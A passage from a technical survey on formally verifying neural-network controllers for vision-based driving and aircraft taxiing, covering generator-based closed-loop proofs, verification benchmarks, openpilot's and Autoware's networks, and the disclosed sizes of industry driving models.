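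The first remedy is composition, which adds the equations of motion to the network so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. The second, unrolling, chains two or three copies of the generator, controller and physics into one larger network so that the rounding happens less often. Each extra copy adds its own latent inputs, so the two-step taxiing network has six inputs. The region where the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240. Computing time rose from 51 hours for the one-step analysis to 3,955 hours for the two-step one.

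In another, harder task, a car has to brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. One network estimates the distance to the vehicle from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a second network chooses the braking force from that distance and the car's speed, 20 times a second. The grid's 10,000 cells cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

One-step analysis proved none of the cells safe, even those where the car is far away and almost stationary, because it rounds the car's possible states out to whole cells. In the cell with a distance of 59.4 to 60 metres and a speed below 0.3 metres per second, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one period. That is enough for some states to cross into the next cell, and the analysis must then allow the car to be anywhere in that cell, up to 60 centimetres closer and again at any speed below 0.3 metres per second. After 99 such steps,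 the analysis allows the car to reach the obstacle.

Two-step analysis proved 384 cells safe, and three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found a crash in 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. Running the controller at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves further in each period, which makes the rounding matter less. But the slower controller brakes worse, and simulations found crashes in 4.4% more cells.

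### Competition benchmarks with a generator inside

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks come from this line of work, and both check a single decision instead of the loop. LinearizeNN uses the taxiing network. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak replace the controller with simple linear formulas, one for each region of the input space, and the verifier has to show that the network stays within a fixed margin of the formula:

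A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

Once that holds in every region, a reachability tool can work with the linear formulas and treat the margin as noise. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools solved all 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. SobolBox, one of the nine, only samples, so eight tools proved the 59 properties. The time limits averaged 15 minutes per instance. With only four inputs to split, even n2v, which finished eighth overall, solved 54 instances.

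The cGAN benchmark has eight much larger networks, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. In each, a generator uses five varying inputs to produce an image of a vehicle, 32 or 64 pixels a side, and a discriminator estimates the vehicle's distance. Of the 21 instances, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20, including 8 proofs. PyRAT solved 19, also including 8 proofs, and NeuralSAT solved 16, including 4 proofs.

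The published results don't match verdicts to network sizes, so they don't establish that a network of 68 million parameters was verified. The 12 counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because either the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the discriminator misjudged a correct picture. Only the second would be a fault in a perception network.

### World models instead of GANs

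More recent studies replace the GAN with a world model, a network trained directly to reproduce what the camera records in a given state. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use no latents in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that latents have no physical meaning, so researchers must choose wide ranges for them, which makes the verifier cover many images that the camera would never take.

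Their model produces exactly one image per state. Its training gives extra weight to the pixels that most affect the controller's command, which they find by covering patches of the image and measuring how much the command changes. It also penalises differences between the commands produced from the real and generated images. On a braking system and three simple control games, the bounds on how well the system meets its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. For the game of balancing a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, they also made the analysis split the starting set along whichever variable most affects the controller's commands. This reduced the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same computing budget.

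In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) criticise models with one image per state for leaving out lighting and weather. Their alternative keeps a latent variable but gives it a physical meaning. In the colour version of the braking task, it represents the sun's elevation, from 0 to 90 degrees. The verifier lets the elevation take a new value at every step, 20 times a second, which is unrealistic but conservative.

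They also built a stronger verification procedure and first ran it on the grey GAN version left partly unresolved in 2024. The procedure simulates thousands of runs per cell to find crashes, then bounds the reachable states forward in time, splitting where the bounds are too loose. If that fails, it stops at an intermediate step and works backwards from the obstacle to show that no state reached by then can still lead to a crash. The procedure settled all 10,000 cells, and the backward analysis contributed 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs. The cells that the earlier method had not resolved took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours.

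The runs last up to 238 control steps, nearly five times the 50 in the quadrotor benchmark. In this model the car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared even without braking, so it stops within 11.9 seconds from any starting speed, and the proofs don't need to cover a longer period.

Most of the 3,464 falsified cells result from the car's braking limit rather than the network's errors. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car at speed v needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. That exceeds the available distance for about 31.5% of the starting states, where no controller could avoid the crash. The network's errors, together with cells that contain states on both sides of this limit, account for only about three percentage points more.

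| Braking analysis | Parameters per control step | Inputs that may vary | Control rate | GPU-hours | Proved | Falsified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey images | 650,000 | 14 over three steps | 20 Hz | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey images | 650,000 | 6 per step | 20 Hz | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Cai and colleagues, colour images | 5.7 million | 14 over three steps | 10 Hz | 3,609 | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |
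| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images | 250,000 | 3 per step | 20 Hz | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

(The parameter counts add up the generator, the perception network and the braking network. Cai and colleagues give the 374 hours as the time for a 10 Hz controller, so the 20 Hz figure may differ.)

The last two rows concern different systems. The original colour version has a GAN with 3.86 million parameters and a perception network with 1.73 million parameters and attention layers. Akinwande and colleagues found that at 20 Hz this problem does not fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card. They replaced the two networks with a world model of 29,000 parameters and a convolutional perception network of 98,000. Nearly all of their open cells are ones the procedure had not yet reached, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

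They measured the cost of attention separately, by giving three perception networks 10 GPU-hours each on the same world model:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The original network estimates distance more than twice as accurately as the other two, but the verifier verifies a twelfth as many cells for it as for the convolutional network. Choosing the convolutional network because it is easier to verify would therefore make the car's distance estimates less accurate.

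### How closely the generators match the camera

Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees are only as strong as the generator's ability to produce the images that occur, and they propose a way to measure that ability. For each of the 10,000 training images, a verifier finds the closest image the generator can produce at the same position. This is more reliable than comparing samples because the verifier searches the whole range of the latents. The method revealed that one version of the generator, which they rejected, drew only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. In the version they used, the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

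All 10,000 images come from a flight simulator and show the same 200 metres of one runway. The measure uses the images on which the generator trained, so it gives no information about rain, dusk or another airport. The proof also doesn't cover small disturbances to the pixels. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found sequences of pixel noise that steer the aircraft off this runway, apparently with the same controller. They suggest adding noise to the verified set in future work, but that would bring back the 128 varying inputs that the generator removed.

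For the braking task, the narrow range of the latents is a bigger concern. The grey generator's four latents follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the proofs let each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Each latent falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. Pictures from outside the range may look much the same, but nobody has shown this. The full solution of the grey benchmark uses the same range. The complaint by Geng and colleagues that latent ranges are too wide doesn't apply here and fits the taxiing generator better, where the proofs cover 64% of the latent values used in training.

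Akinwande and colleagues compared the generators with simulator images that they had kept out of their own models' training:

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error, out of 255 | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 10 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 8 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 47 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 43 | 0.713 |
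| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 49 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 30 | 0.823 |

The pixel error is a root mean square, and a structural similarity of 1 means identical pictures. Even the best braking model has an error of 30 steps, while changing every pixel by one or two steps can be enough to change an ordinary classifier's answer. These errors may be less harmful than an attack of the same size, because nobody chose them to fool the network. But they are too large to assume that a proof about the generated image also holds for the real one.

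The comparison probably favours the world models. The colour world model receives the sun's height for each test image, whereas the GANs run with their latents fixed at the centre of the range. The braking GANs' training images are unpublished, so those GANs may have learned from a different scene. On the taxiing task, the comparison instead favours the GAN, because it had already trained on the test images.

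Cai and colleagues write that "safety of the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world" and defend their method as an addition to simulation and testing. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. They also don't claim that their proofs account for rounding errors, because they compute the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic. Failures found in the model are easier to apply to the real system than proofs, because an engineer can recreate the situation and check whether the real system fails too.

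### A racing car steered by LiDAR

LiDAR measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays, so in a corridor with straight walls, geometry can replace the trained generator. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach for a one-tenth-scale car that drives down a hallway and around a right-angled corner at up to 2.4 metres per second. The network sets the steering angle from the LiDAR readings ten times a second. The specification requires that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 control steps.

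If a wall lies at distance d and a ray meets it at an angle a from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos(a). With d = 0.5 metres, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by less than a tenth of a millimetre for a ray pointing straight at the wall, but by 32 centimetres for a ray at 80 degrees. A ray near the corner can also hit either of two walls, and the verification tool, Verisig, has to follow both possibilities. Verisig therefore had to cut the strip into pieces of 0.5 or even 0.2 centimetres and analyse each separately.

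| Rays | Neurons per layer (two layers) | Parameters | Controllers proved | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 5,633 | 5 of 6 | 1.1 to 2.4 hours |
| 21 | 128 | 19,457 | 2 of 6 | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| 41 | 64 | 6,913 | 1 of 1, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| 41 | 128 | 22,017 | 0 of 1 | Stopped |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | 8,193 or 24,577 | 0 of 2 | Stopped |

The full scan has 1,081 rays, but even with 41 rays, the 100 pieces took about 330 hours of processor time in total. In most cases the network accounted for about a tenth of the work or less, and the rest went on the car's motion and the rays, so a faster network verifier alone would have helped little. These 2019 figures come from one tool and don't show what current tools could do.

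Unlike the camera studies, this one tested the controllers on a physical car. Each of the 12 controllers that used 21 LiDAR rays drove the car in a hallway ten times with the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Controllers | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Two proved, in pieces of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five proved, in pieces of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
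| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the hallway that resembled the model, controllers without a proof did as well as those with one, which doesn't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. In the ordinary hallway, two controllers with a proof crashed in 18 of 20 runs. A LiDAR ray that bounces off a shiny surface gives a reading as if nothing were there, and the geometric model doesn't include such readings.

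The two controllers that crashed had needed the smallest pieces, which suggests that a difficult proof may mean the network overreacts to small changes. But they were also trained with a different algorithm from the five reliable ones. The sixth controller trained with the better algorithm had no proof because the verification tool crashed on it, but it still completed nine of its ten runs safely.

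Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but they could not train a controller that withstood such faults. Such a controller would also be harder to verify. If any five or fewer of the 21 rays may fail, a tool that handled each pattern of failures separately would have to check 27,896 patterns at every control step.

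## Openpilot and Autoware, driving networks whose size can be checked

Unlike the perception networks in the runway and braking studies, which exist only for research, openpilot's networks drive customers' cars. Anyone can download them, whereas Tesla and Waymo do not release theirs. The San Diego company comma.ai sells a $999 windscreen-mounted device with cameras and a computer that runs openpilot, an open-source program that steers the car and on some models also controls the accelerator and brakes. The company says more than 30,000 cars have one of its devices. Openpilot is a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road at all times (*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, 2025).

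### Parameters from 2022 to 2026

In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) analyzed openpilot and rebuilt its driving network, then called Supercombo. A standard image network, EfficientNet-B2, turned two consecutive camera frames into 1,024 numbers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer with a memory, combined these with information from earlier frames. The last layers produced 6,609 numbers, including five possible paths for the car, the lane lines and the position of the vehicle ahead.

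Chen and colleagues give 9.2 million parameters for EfficientNet-B2 alone. The layer sizes in their reconstruction allow an estimate for the whole network:

| Part | Arithmetic | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 without its classification layer | 9.2 million − 1.4 million | 7.8 million |
| Convolution from 1,408 channels to 32 | 1,408 × 32 × 9 | 0.4 million |
| GRU with 1,024 inputs and 512 units | 3 × 512 × (1,024 + 512) | 2.4 million |
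| One layer from the GRU to the outputs | 512 × 6,609 | 3.4 million |
| Total | | 14.0 million |

The last row before the total is the least certain, because comma.ai may have used several smaller layers there. Without that row, the count is 10.6 million.

The network that now runs on the device has 29 million parameters, according to *AMD YES！老哥给老车插上显卡，手搓「真智驾」* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr. That is two to three times the 2022 figure, or growth of 19% to 27% a year. It grew so slowly because of the hardware. The comma 3X and the comma four both use the Snapdragon 845, a phone chip, within a power budget of about 10 watts. The driving network runs 20 times a second, so each run has to finish within 50 milliseconds while sharing the graphics processor with other programs.

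In August 2026 comma.ai removed that limit by selling a kit called chestnut, which connects a desktop graphics card to the comma four. The first driving model for the kit has 880 million parameters, according to ifanr. Comma.ai rounds this to a billion, but it also says the model has 30 times as many parameters as the 29-million-parameter model on the device. That would be 870 million, so ifanr's figure looks right. Ifanr's article shows a 2021 Toyota Alphard using the system on a motorway.

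| | 2022 | 2026, on the device | 2026, with chestnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 to 14 million | 29 million | 880 million |
| Size at two bytes per parameter | 21 to 28 MB | 58 MB | 1.8 GB |
| Share of VGG-16's parameters | 8% to 10% | 21% | 640% |
| Processor | Phone-class chip | Snapdragon 845 | AMD Radeon RX 9060 with 8 GB |

The count grew 63 to 83 times in about four years, from 2022 to the chestnut model. Nearly all of the increase came from one change of hardware, so it doesn't establish a trend.

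The 2-billion-parameter network mentioned in some descriptions of openpilot is the world model, a simulator that generates driving video. According to the release notes *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai uses it to train the much smaller driving network and ships only the driving network.

By parameter count alone, the on-device network is well within the range verifiers have handled. VGG-16 is nearly five times larger, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. But some of those specifications let only one pixel change, while a driving network receives a new image every 50 milliseconds, with almost every pixel different.

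### Input values

Openpilot shrinks its images before passing them to the network. The 2022 network took 12 × 128 × 256 = 393,216 values for two frames from one camera. Comma.ai later added a second camera with a wider view. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an independent write-up of the public code, lists the current input as 3 × 128 × 256 values for each of the two cameras. The table compares these networks with the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets, which have 3,072 and 9,408 varying inputs.

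| Input | Values | Multiple of 3,072 | Multiple of 9,408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openpilot 2022, two frames | 393,216 | 128 | 42 |
| Openpilot 2026, one frame from each camera | 196,608 | 64 | 21 |
| Openpilot 2026, the ten frames behind one decision | 1,966,080 | 640 | 209 |
| Openpilot's driver-monitoring network, 1,440 × 960 pixels | 1,382,400 | 450 | 147 |

The 2026 figures could be too low. If the network still stacks two frames per camera in the 2022 format, one pass takes 786,432 input values.

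Inputs of this size require a lot of memory but don't by themselves rule out verification. The last layer of EfficientNet-B2 in the 2022 network has 1,408 × 4 × 8 = 45,056 outputs. Storing one linear bound per output, with a four-byte coefficient for every input value, takes 71 GB. The same calculation for VGG-16 gave about 60 GB, and α,β-CROWN can process such a layer in batches, so a verifier could probably compute some bounds for the 2022 network. Whether those bounds would be tight enough to prove anything depends mostly on the network's operations.

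### Operations with loose bounds

If comma.ai kept to the standard designs, the 2022 network and its successors have almost no plain ReLU layers. In 2026 the image network is a FastViT, which mixes convolutions with ideas from vision transformers, and a small transformer has replaced the GRU.

| Operation | Where it occurs | Difficulty for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth activation functions (SiLU, GELU) | Standard EfficientNet and FastViT | No neuron becomes exactly linear, so splitting reduces the error without removing it |
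| Scaling each channel by a factor computed from the image | Standard EfficientNet | Product of two uncertain numbers |
| GRU gates | 2022 network | Products again, and errors carry over to the next frame |
| Attention with softmax | 2026 transformer | Products, and weights whose sum the bounds may lose |
| Choosing one of five paths | 2022 network | The output jumps when the preferred path changes |

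Several verifiers accept some of these operations. The competition's vision transformers contain attention, and the spacecraft docking controller contains smooth neurons. But the bounds verifiers compute for such operations can be too loose to prove safety, as the path choice shows. Suppose a box lies in the road and the network gives nearly equal scores to two safe paths, one passing a metre to the left of the box and one a metre to the right. A verifier that cannot determine which path scores higher has to allow both. If it stores the result as an interval from −1 to 1 metre, the interval contains 0, a path that hits the box. The proof fails although the network never chooses that path. A verifier can fix this by treating the two choices as separate cases, but that requires more splitting.

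Replacing the GRU probably made verification easier. At 20 frames a second, a GRU updates its memory 72,000 times in an hour of driving, and the bounds on that memory can widen at every update. The current transformer uses only the last two seconds, at five frames a second, so each decision depends on ten frames.

### The policy network on its own

Since release 0.10, comma.ai has shipped the driving model as two files. The vision network turns the camera images into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The policy network, a small transformer, reads ten of these vectors and returns two numbers, the desired curvature of the path and the desired acceleration. Both files are in ONNX, the format VNN-COMP uses to distribute its networks.

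Duong and colleagues had to search for a good place to cut a ResNet so that they could verify it in parts. Comma.ai has already made such a cut at a point where few values pass through. The policy network has 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 inputs, close to the TinyImageNet ResNet's 9,408. If each frame counts as one token, ten tokens give at most 100 attention scores per head. Release notes for *openpilot 0.10.3* describe a change to causal attention, in which a frame can use only itself and earlier frames, which lowers this maximum to 55. The competition's two vision transformers compute 25 and 289 scores per head, so verifiers already attempt attention of the policy network's size.

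Its training may help too. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* reports that comma.ai adds random noise to the vision network's output during training, which limits the information passing through to about 700 bits. Spread evenly over 1,024 numbers, that is 0.68 bits each. A number with noise added carries

½ × log2(1 + S/N) bits

where S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. For 0.68 bits the ratio is about 1.6, which means that the noise is typically about 80% as large as the signal. A policy that drives well under so much noise should not react violently to small changes in its inputs. That is encouraging, but random noise almost never finds the worst combination of 10,240 changes, and a proof has to cover it.

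The harder problem is the specification. The 1,024 numbers have no defined meanings, so nobody can write down which vectors mean "stopped car ahead". One could take a box around the vectors from many photographs of stopped cars, as the safeNLP benchmark does with sentences, but a proof would not cover photographs whose vectors fall outside the box. Proving that every photograph of a stopped car produces a vector inside the box would require verifying the vision network, which receives nearly all of the input values.

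### Closing the loop

A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the car, and openpilot runs on more than 325 car models. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* describe a program that learns, while driving, how long the car takes to respond to a steering command, because this delay differs between models and even between cars of the same model. A proof that assumes one delay would not cover the others. A verifier could allow a range of delays, as it does for starting positions, but it would then have to track another uncertain quantity over hundreds of control steps.

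The proof would also need a substitute for the camera. The braking studies used generators with 29,000 to 3.86 million parameters. Comma.ai uses much larger generators to train its driving network in simulation. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 250 million, 500 million and a billion parameters, and the larger versions produced better images. The 2-billion-parameter version behind release 0.11 has 69,000 times as many parameters as the colour world model from the braking task, and it needs 15 passes to produce one frame.

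Even the simulators in the 2025 paper were imperfect. When Goff and colleagues ordered a sideways shift of half a metre, the car in the generated video moved less than that. This matters little for training, because the company adds noise to the car's movements anyway. In a proof, however, a simulator that understates how far the car drifts can make an unsafe network look safe.

Another option is to retrain Supercombo to make it easier to verify, but outsiders can't do this because Comma.ai publishes the weights and keeps the training system and most of the data private. In 2022, Chen and colleagues instead trained a replacement on public data. They ran it in a real car alternately with Supercombo, taking the path from their own network and all other outputs from Supercombo. On highways, their network performed about as well. Researchers could use the same setup to test a network built for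 verification on a real road and see how much driving quality it loses.

### Tests, safety limits and crashes

Researchers outside the company have tested openpilot for failures. *LanEvil* (2024) describes an experiment in which openpilot drove at up to 45 miles per hour in the simulator CARLA, on roads with misleading features added. With damage painted into the road surface, it strayed more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of the frames. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has about 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so the deviation used up nearly a third of that space.

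Comma.ai puts its most rigorous checks on a different component, a separate microcontroller called panda between the device and the car's internal network. Every command has to pass through it. Whatever the neural network produces, panda blocks all commands after the driver brakes and limits how quickly the steering can act, so that a full steering command takes about 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways.

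Comma.ai can test this code thoroughly because the rules are simple comparisons. If a rule rejects every steering command above 300 units, tests at 300 and 301 cover the place where it could go wrong. *openpilot 0.11* gives this as the reason for testing only around the boundaries. The company also plants deliberate errors in the code and checks that its tests catch them, which takes 30 seconds. Neither method carries over to the driving network, where nobody has a list of the boundaries.

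Limits on steering cannot make a car brake. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* summarises the design principle as "doing nothing is always a safe option", which is usually true when the driver is attentive. It also says that safety depends only on panda, the driver-monitoring system and the car's own safety systems, not on the neural network. But the driver-monitoring system is itself a neural network that estimates where the driver is looking from a 1,440 by 960 pixel image of the cabin, so the safety case still depends on a network with 1.4 million inputs.

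In September 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary investigation into comma.ai's openpilot. It covers about 30,000 devices, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) in the Chinese car industry magazine 汽车商业评论. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11. ifanr describes one in Missouri, where a Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at 82 miles per hour after the driver had switched on openpilot and fallen asleep.

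These crashes don't yet show that the driving network failed. A device can be switched on without driving the car, as 汽车商业评论 points out, and on some models the manufacturer's cruise control handles the braking. In such a car, no proof about openpilot's network would cover the braking.

The camera-based braking proofs concern the same kind of accident at lower speeds, on a grid that ends at 30 metres per second and 60 metres from the obstacle. The Accord was travelling at 36.7 metres per second and would have needed 85 metres to stop with the braking force in those studies.

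### Autoware and Apollo

Autoware is an open-source collection of software for self-driving vehicles, and its networks vary greatly in how close they are to deployment. METEOR, which the Autoware Foundation publishes as a research model, has the largest input. It takes images from eight cameras at 768 by 432 pixels, which makes 8 × 3 × 768 × 432 = 7,962,624 values, or 846 times as many as the TinyImageNet ResNet. One linear bound would take 32 MB, so a 24 GB graphics card could hold about 750 of them. METEOR does not run in traffic, and its documentation states that it "must not control a vehicle on public roads".

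The instructions in Autoware's *tensorrt vad* are for running another network in the CARLA simulator, one that plans the vehicle's path directly from camera images. Before running the network, the software converts its ONNX files into a version optimised for the local graphics card, and openpilot does something similar on its own chip. This complicates verification because a verifier reads the original file. If the conversion rounds numbers differently, the proof covers a slightly different network from the one that drives the vehicle.

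Rounding matters more for *Vision Pilot*, a Level 2 system in the Autoware project that uses a single front camera. Its developers want carmakers to build it into production cars. They call it "safety certifiable", which describes an aim, not a certificate. It has to run on chips that perform 3 to 5 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the network in the car can differ noticeably from the one its developers trained, and a proof would have to cover the 8-bit version.

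Autoware also includes more conventional detectors, such as YOLOX for camera images and CenterPoint for LiDAR. The Japanese company TIER IV has run Autoware-based buses on public roads. YOLOX-s, the small public version of YOLOX, has 9.0 million parameters and normally takes 640 by 640 pixel images, or 1.2 million input values. The Collins Aerospace network has the same number of inputs, and verifiers have produced counterexamples but no proofs for it.

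LiDAR detectors add a difficulty that camera-based detectors do not have. CenterPoint first sorts the laser points into grid cells, so moving a point a millimetre across a cell boundary changes the network's input abruptly. With 40 points near a boundary, a verifier may have to consider up to 2^40 arrangements, about a trillion, before it reaches the first layer. Baidu's Apollo, the other large open-source driving system, uses both LiDAR and cameras. *LanEvil* includes Apollo in the same simulated road tests as openpilot.

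## Driving models with billions of parameters

Tesla, Waymo, XPeng and Li Auto keep their driving networks private, unlike comma.ai, so most figures for the size of these networks come from press releases or executives' remarks. The largest figures also tend to describe networks that never enter a car. A company may have a research model described in a paper, a large model that runs in a data centre and helps with training, and a smaller model that drives. Only the network in the car needs a safety proof, and companies often say least about its size.

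### How a large network trains a small one

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes teachers that are too big to run in a vehicle, and too big even for simulating hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud. Waymo therefore distils them into students for both jobs. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* mentions training the student to reproduce either the teacher's outputs alone or both the outputs and the values in the teacher's inner layers.

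Suppose a recorded driver passed a pedestrian at the kerb without slowing down. The ordinary training label is "keep speed", with probability 1. A good teacher might give 0.70 to keeping speed, 0.25 to slowing down and 0.05 to changing lanes. Distillation penalises the student's probabilities q for differing from the teacher's probabilities p:

penalty = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

A student that outputs 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a penalty of 0.23, and one that matches the teacher has a penalty of 0. Ordinary training uses only the recorded label, "keep speed", and its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the student gives that label. This penalty is 0.11 for the first student and 0.36 for the second, so it would favour the student that gives little weight to the pedestrian. The teacher can also label recordings that no person has annotated.

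Speed is a bigger obstacle than memory to running the largest driving models in a car. NVIDIA's largest open driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and needs about 76 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 GB. Storing the model's 32-billion-parameter main part in four bits per weight would shrink that part to 16 GB, but the chip would still take about 59 milliseconds to read all those weights once. The model writes an explanation before it plans a path, and it normally reads all the weights once for each token. A 40-token explanation would take 2.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 70 metres.

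A proof about the teacher does not guarantee anything about the student, because the student only approximates the teacher on the recordings used in training. Extending the proof to the student would require showing that both networks give nearly the same path for every input, and the verifier would have to analyze both networks to show this. The verifier therefore has to work on the student, in the low-precision form that runs on the chip.

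A company that distills a model chooses the student's architecture, so it could pick one that verifiers handle well, such as a smaller network with ReLU neurons. But such a student would drive worse. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compared models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found consistent improvements with size.

### Disclosed sizes

| Model | Role | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
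| Alpamayo 1 Nano and 1.5 Nano | Teacher, in the cloud | 10 billion each | Published weights |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Teacher, in the cloud | 34 billion | Published weights |
| Students of Alpamayo | In the vehicle | Not stated | |
| Waymo Foundation Model, teachers and students | Cloud and vehicle | Not stated | |
| Tesla FSD v14 | In the vehicle | About 1 billion | Executives' remarks |
| Tesla FSD v15 | In the vehicle | About 10 billion | Executives' remarks |
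| Tesla Reality View | In the vehicle, display only | 1 billion | Executive's remark |
| XPeng base model | Teacher, in the cloud | At least 72 billion | Company statement |
| XPeng VLA 2.0 | In the vehicle | "Billions" | Company statement |
| XPeng VLA 630 | In the vehicle | 3.5 times its predecessor | Company statement |
| Li Auto base model | Teacher, in the cloud | 32 billion | Executive's remark |
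| Li Auto's distilled model | In the vehicle | 3.2 billion | Executive's remark |

Alpamayo is the only family here whose size outsiders can check, but its published networks don't drive customers' cars. NVIDIA offers them as teacher models for training smaller networks, and expects the first production vehicles with these distilled versions around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Some reports put Alpamayo 2 Super at 32 billion parameters, but that figure leaves out the 2.3-billion-parameter part that plans the vehicle's path.

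Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD (Full Self-Driving) on 21 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026) cites Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, for the growth from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, while Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15*, cites Elon Musk. Neither account makes clear whether the 10 billion parameters belong to one network or several, or whether the system uses all of them on every image.

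The same car also runs a second large network. According to Musk, a model with 1 billion parameters draws the new driving display as live video (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*). A fault in this model could mislead a supervising driver, but the model doesn't steer the car.

XPeng's statements about the size of its driving models are hard to combine. T3's *Chinese EV-maker Xpeng reveals plans to have its flying cars* reports the company's claim that its in-car model has billions of parameters and that rivals generally use tens of millions. Openpilot's 29 million would fit that description. Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Unveils Second-Gen VLA Model* (2026) reports that the second-generation model has 3.5 times as many parameters as its predecessor and 15 times as many as the industry's standard vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in images and text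 and output driving actions.

If "billions" means at least 2 billion, the new version has at least 7 billion parameters, and the standard VLA would have at least 470 million. That is far more than tens of millions, so XPeng is probably comparing itself with two different groups of rivals. KrASIA's *China’s automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving* reports that the teacher has 72 billion parameters or more.

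Li Auto has given the clearest parameter counts for both a teacher model and its student. *VLA Large Model Applications in Automotive and Robotics Research Report, 2025* recounts a May 2025 interview in which the founder, Li Xiang, described a 32-billion-parameter cloud model and a 3.2-billion-parameter model distilled from it. Both figures come from that one interview. The company has since announced newer models, so the 3.2 billion figure may be out of date.

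Waymo, which runs a driverless robotaxi service, gives no parameter counts in its two long descriptions of its AI, nor any figure for its onboard computer. Jyh-Jing Hwang and colleagues published Waymo's research model EMMA in 2024. They built it on Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, but that doesn't show what runs in the taxis. The British company Wayve said its 2023 simulator, GAIA-1, has more than 9 billion parameters. GAIA-1 generates driving video, much like comma.ai's world model, and doesn't control a car.

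### Tenfold growth in about a year

Tesla's in-car network grew about tenfold between October 2025, when the company shipped version 14, and November 2026. The larger model arrived late. 32cars.ru's *Tesla outlines 2026 FSD* reports that Musk expected it in January or February 2026, but in April he assigned it to version 15, according to Teslarati. Openpilot's jump to 880 million parameters needed new hardware, but Tesla told JPMorgan that its existing computer, AI4, was enough for version 15, Electrek reported.

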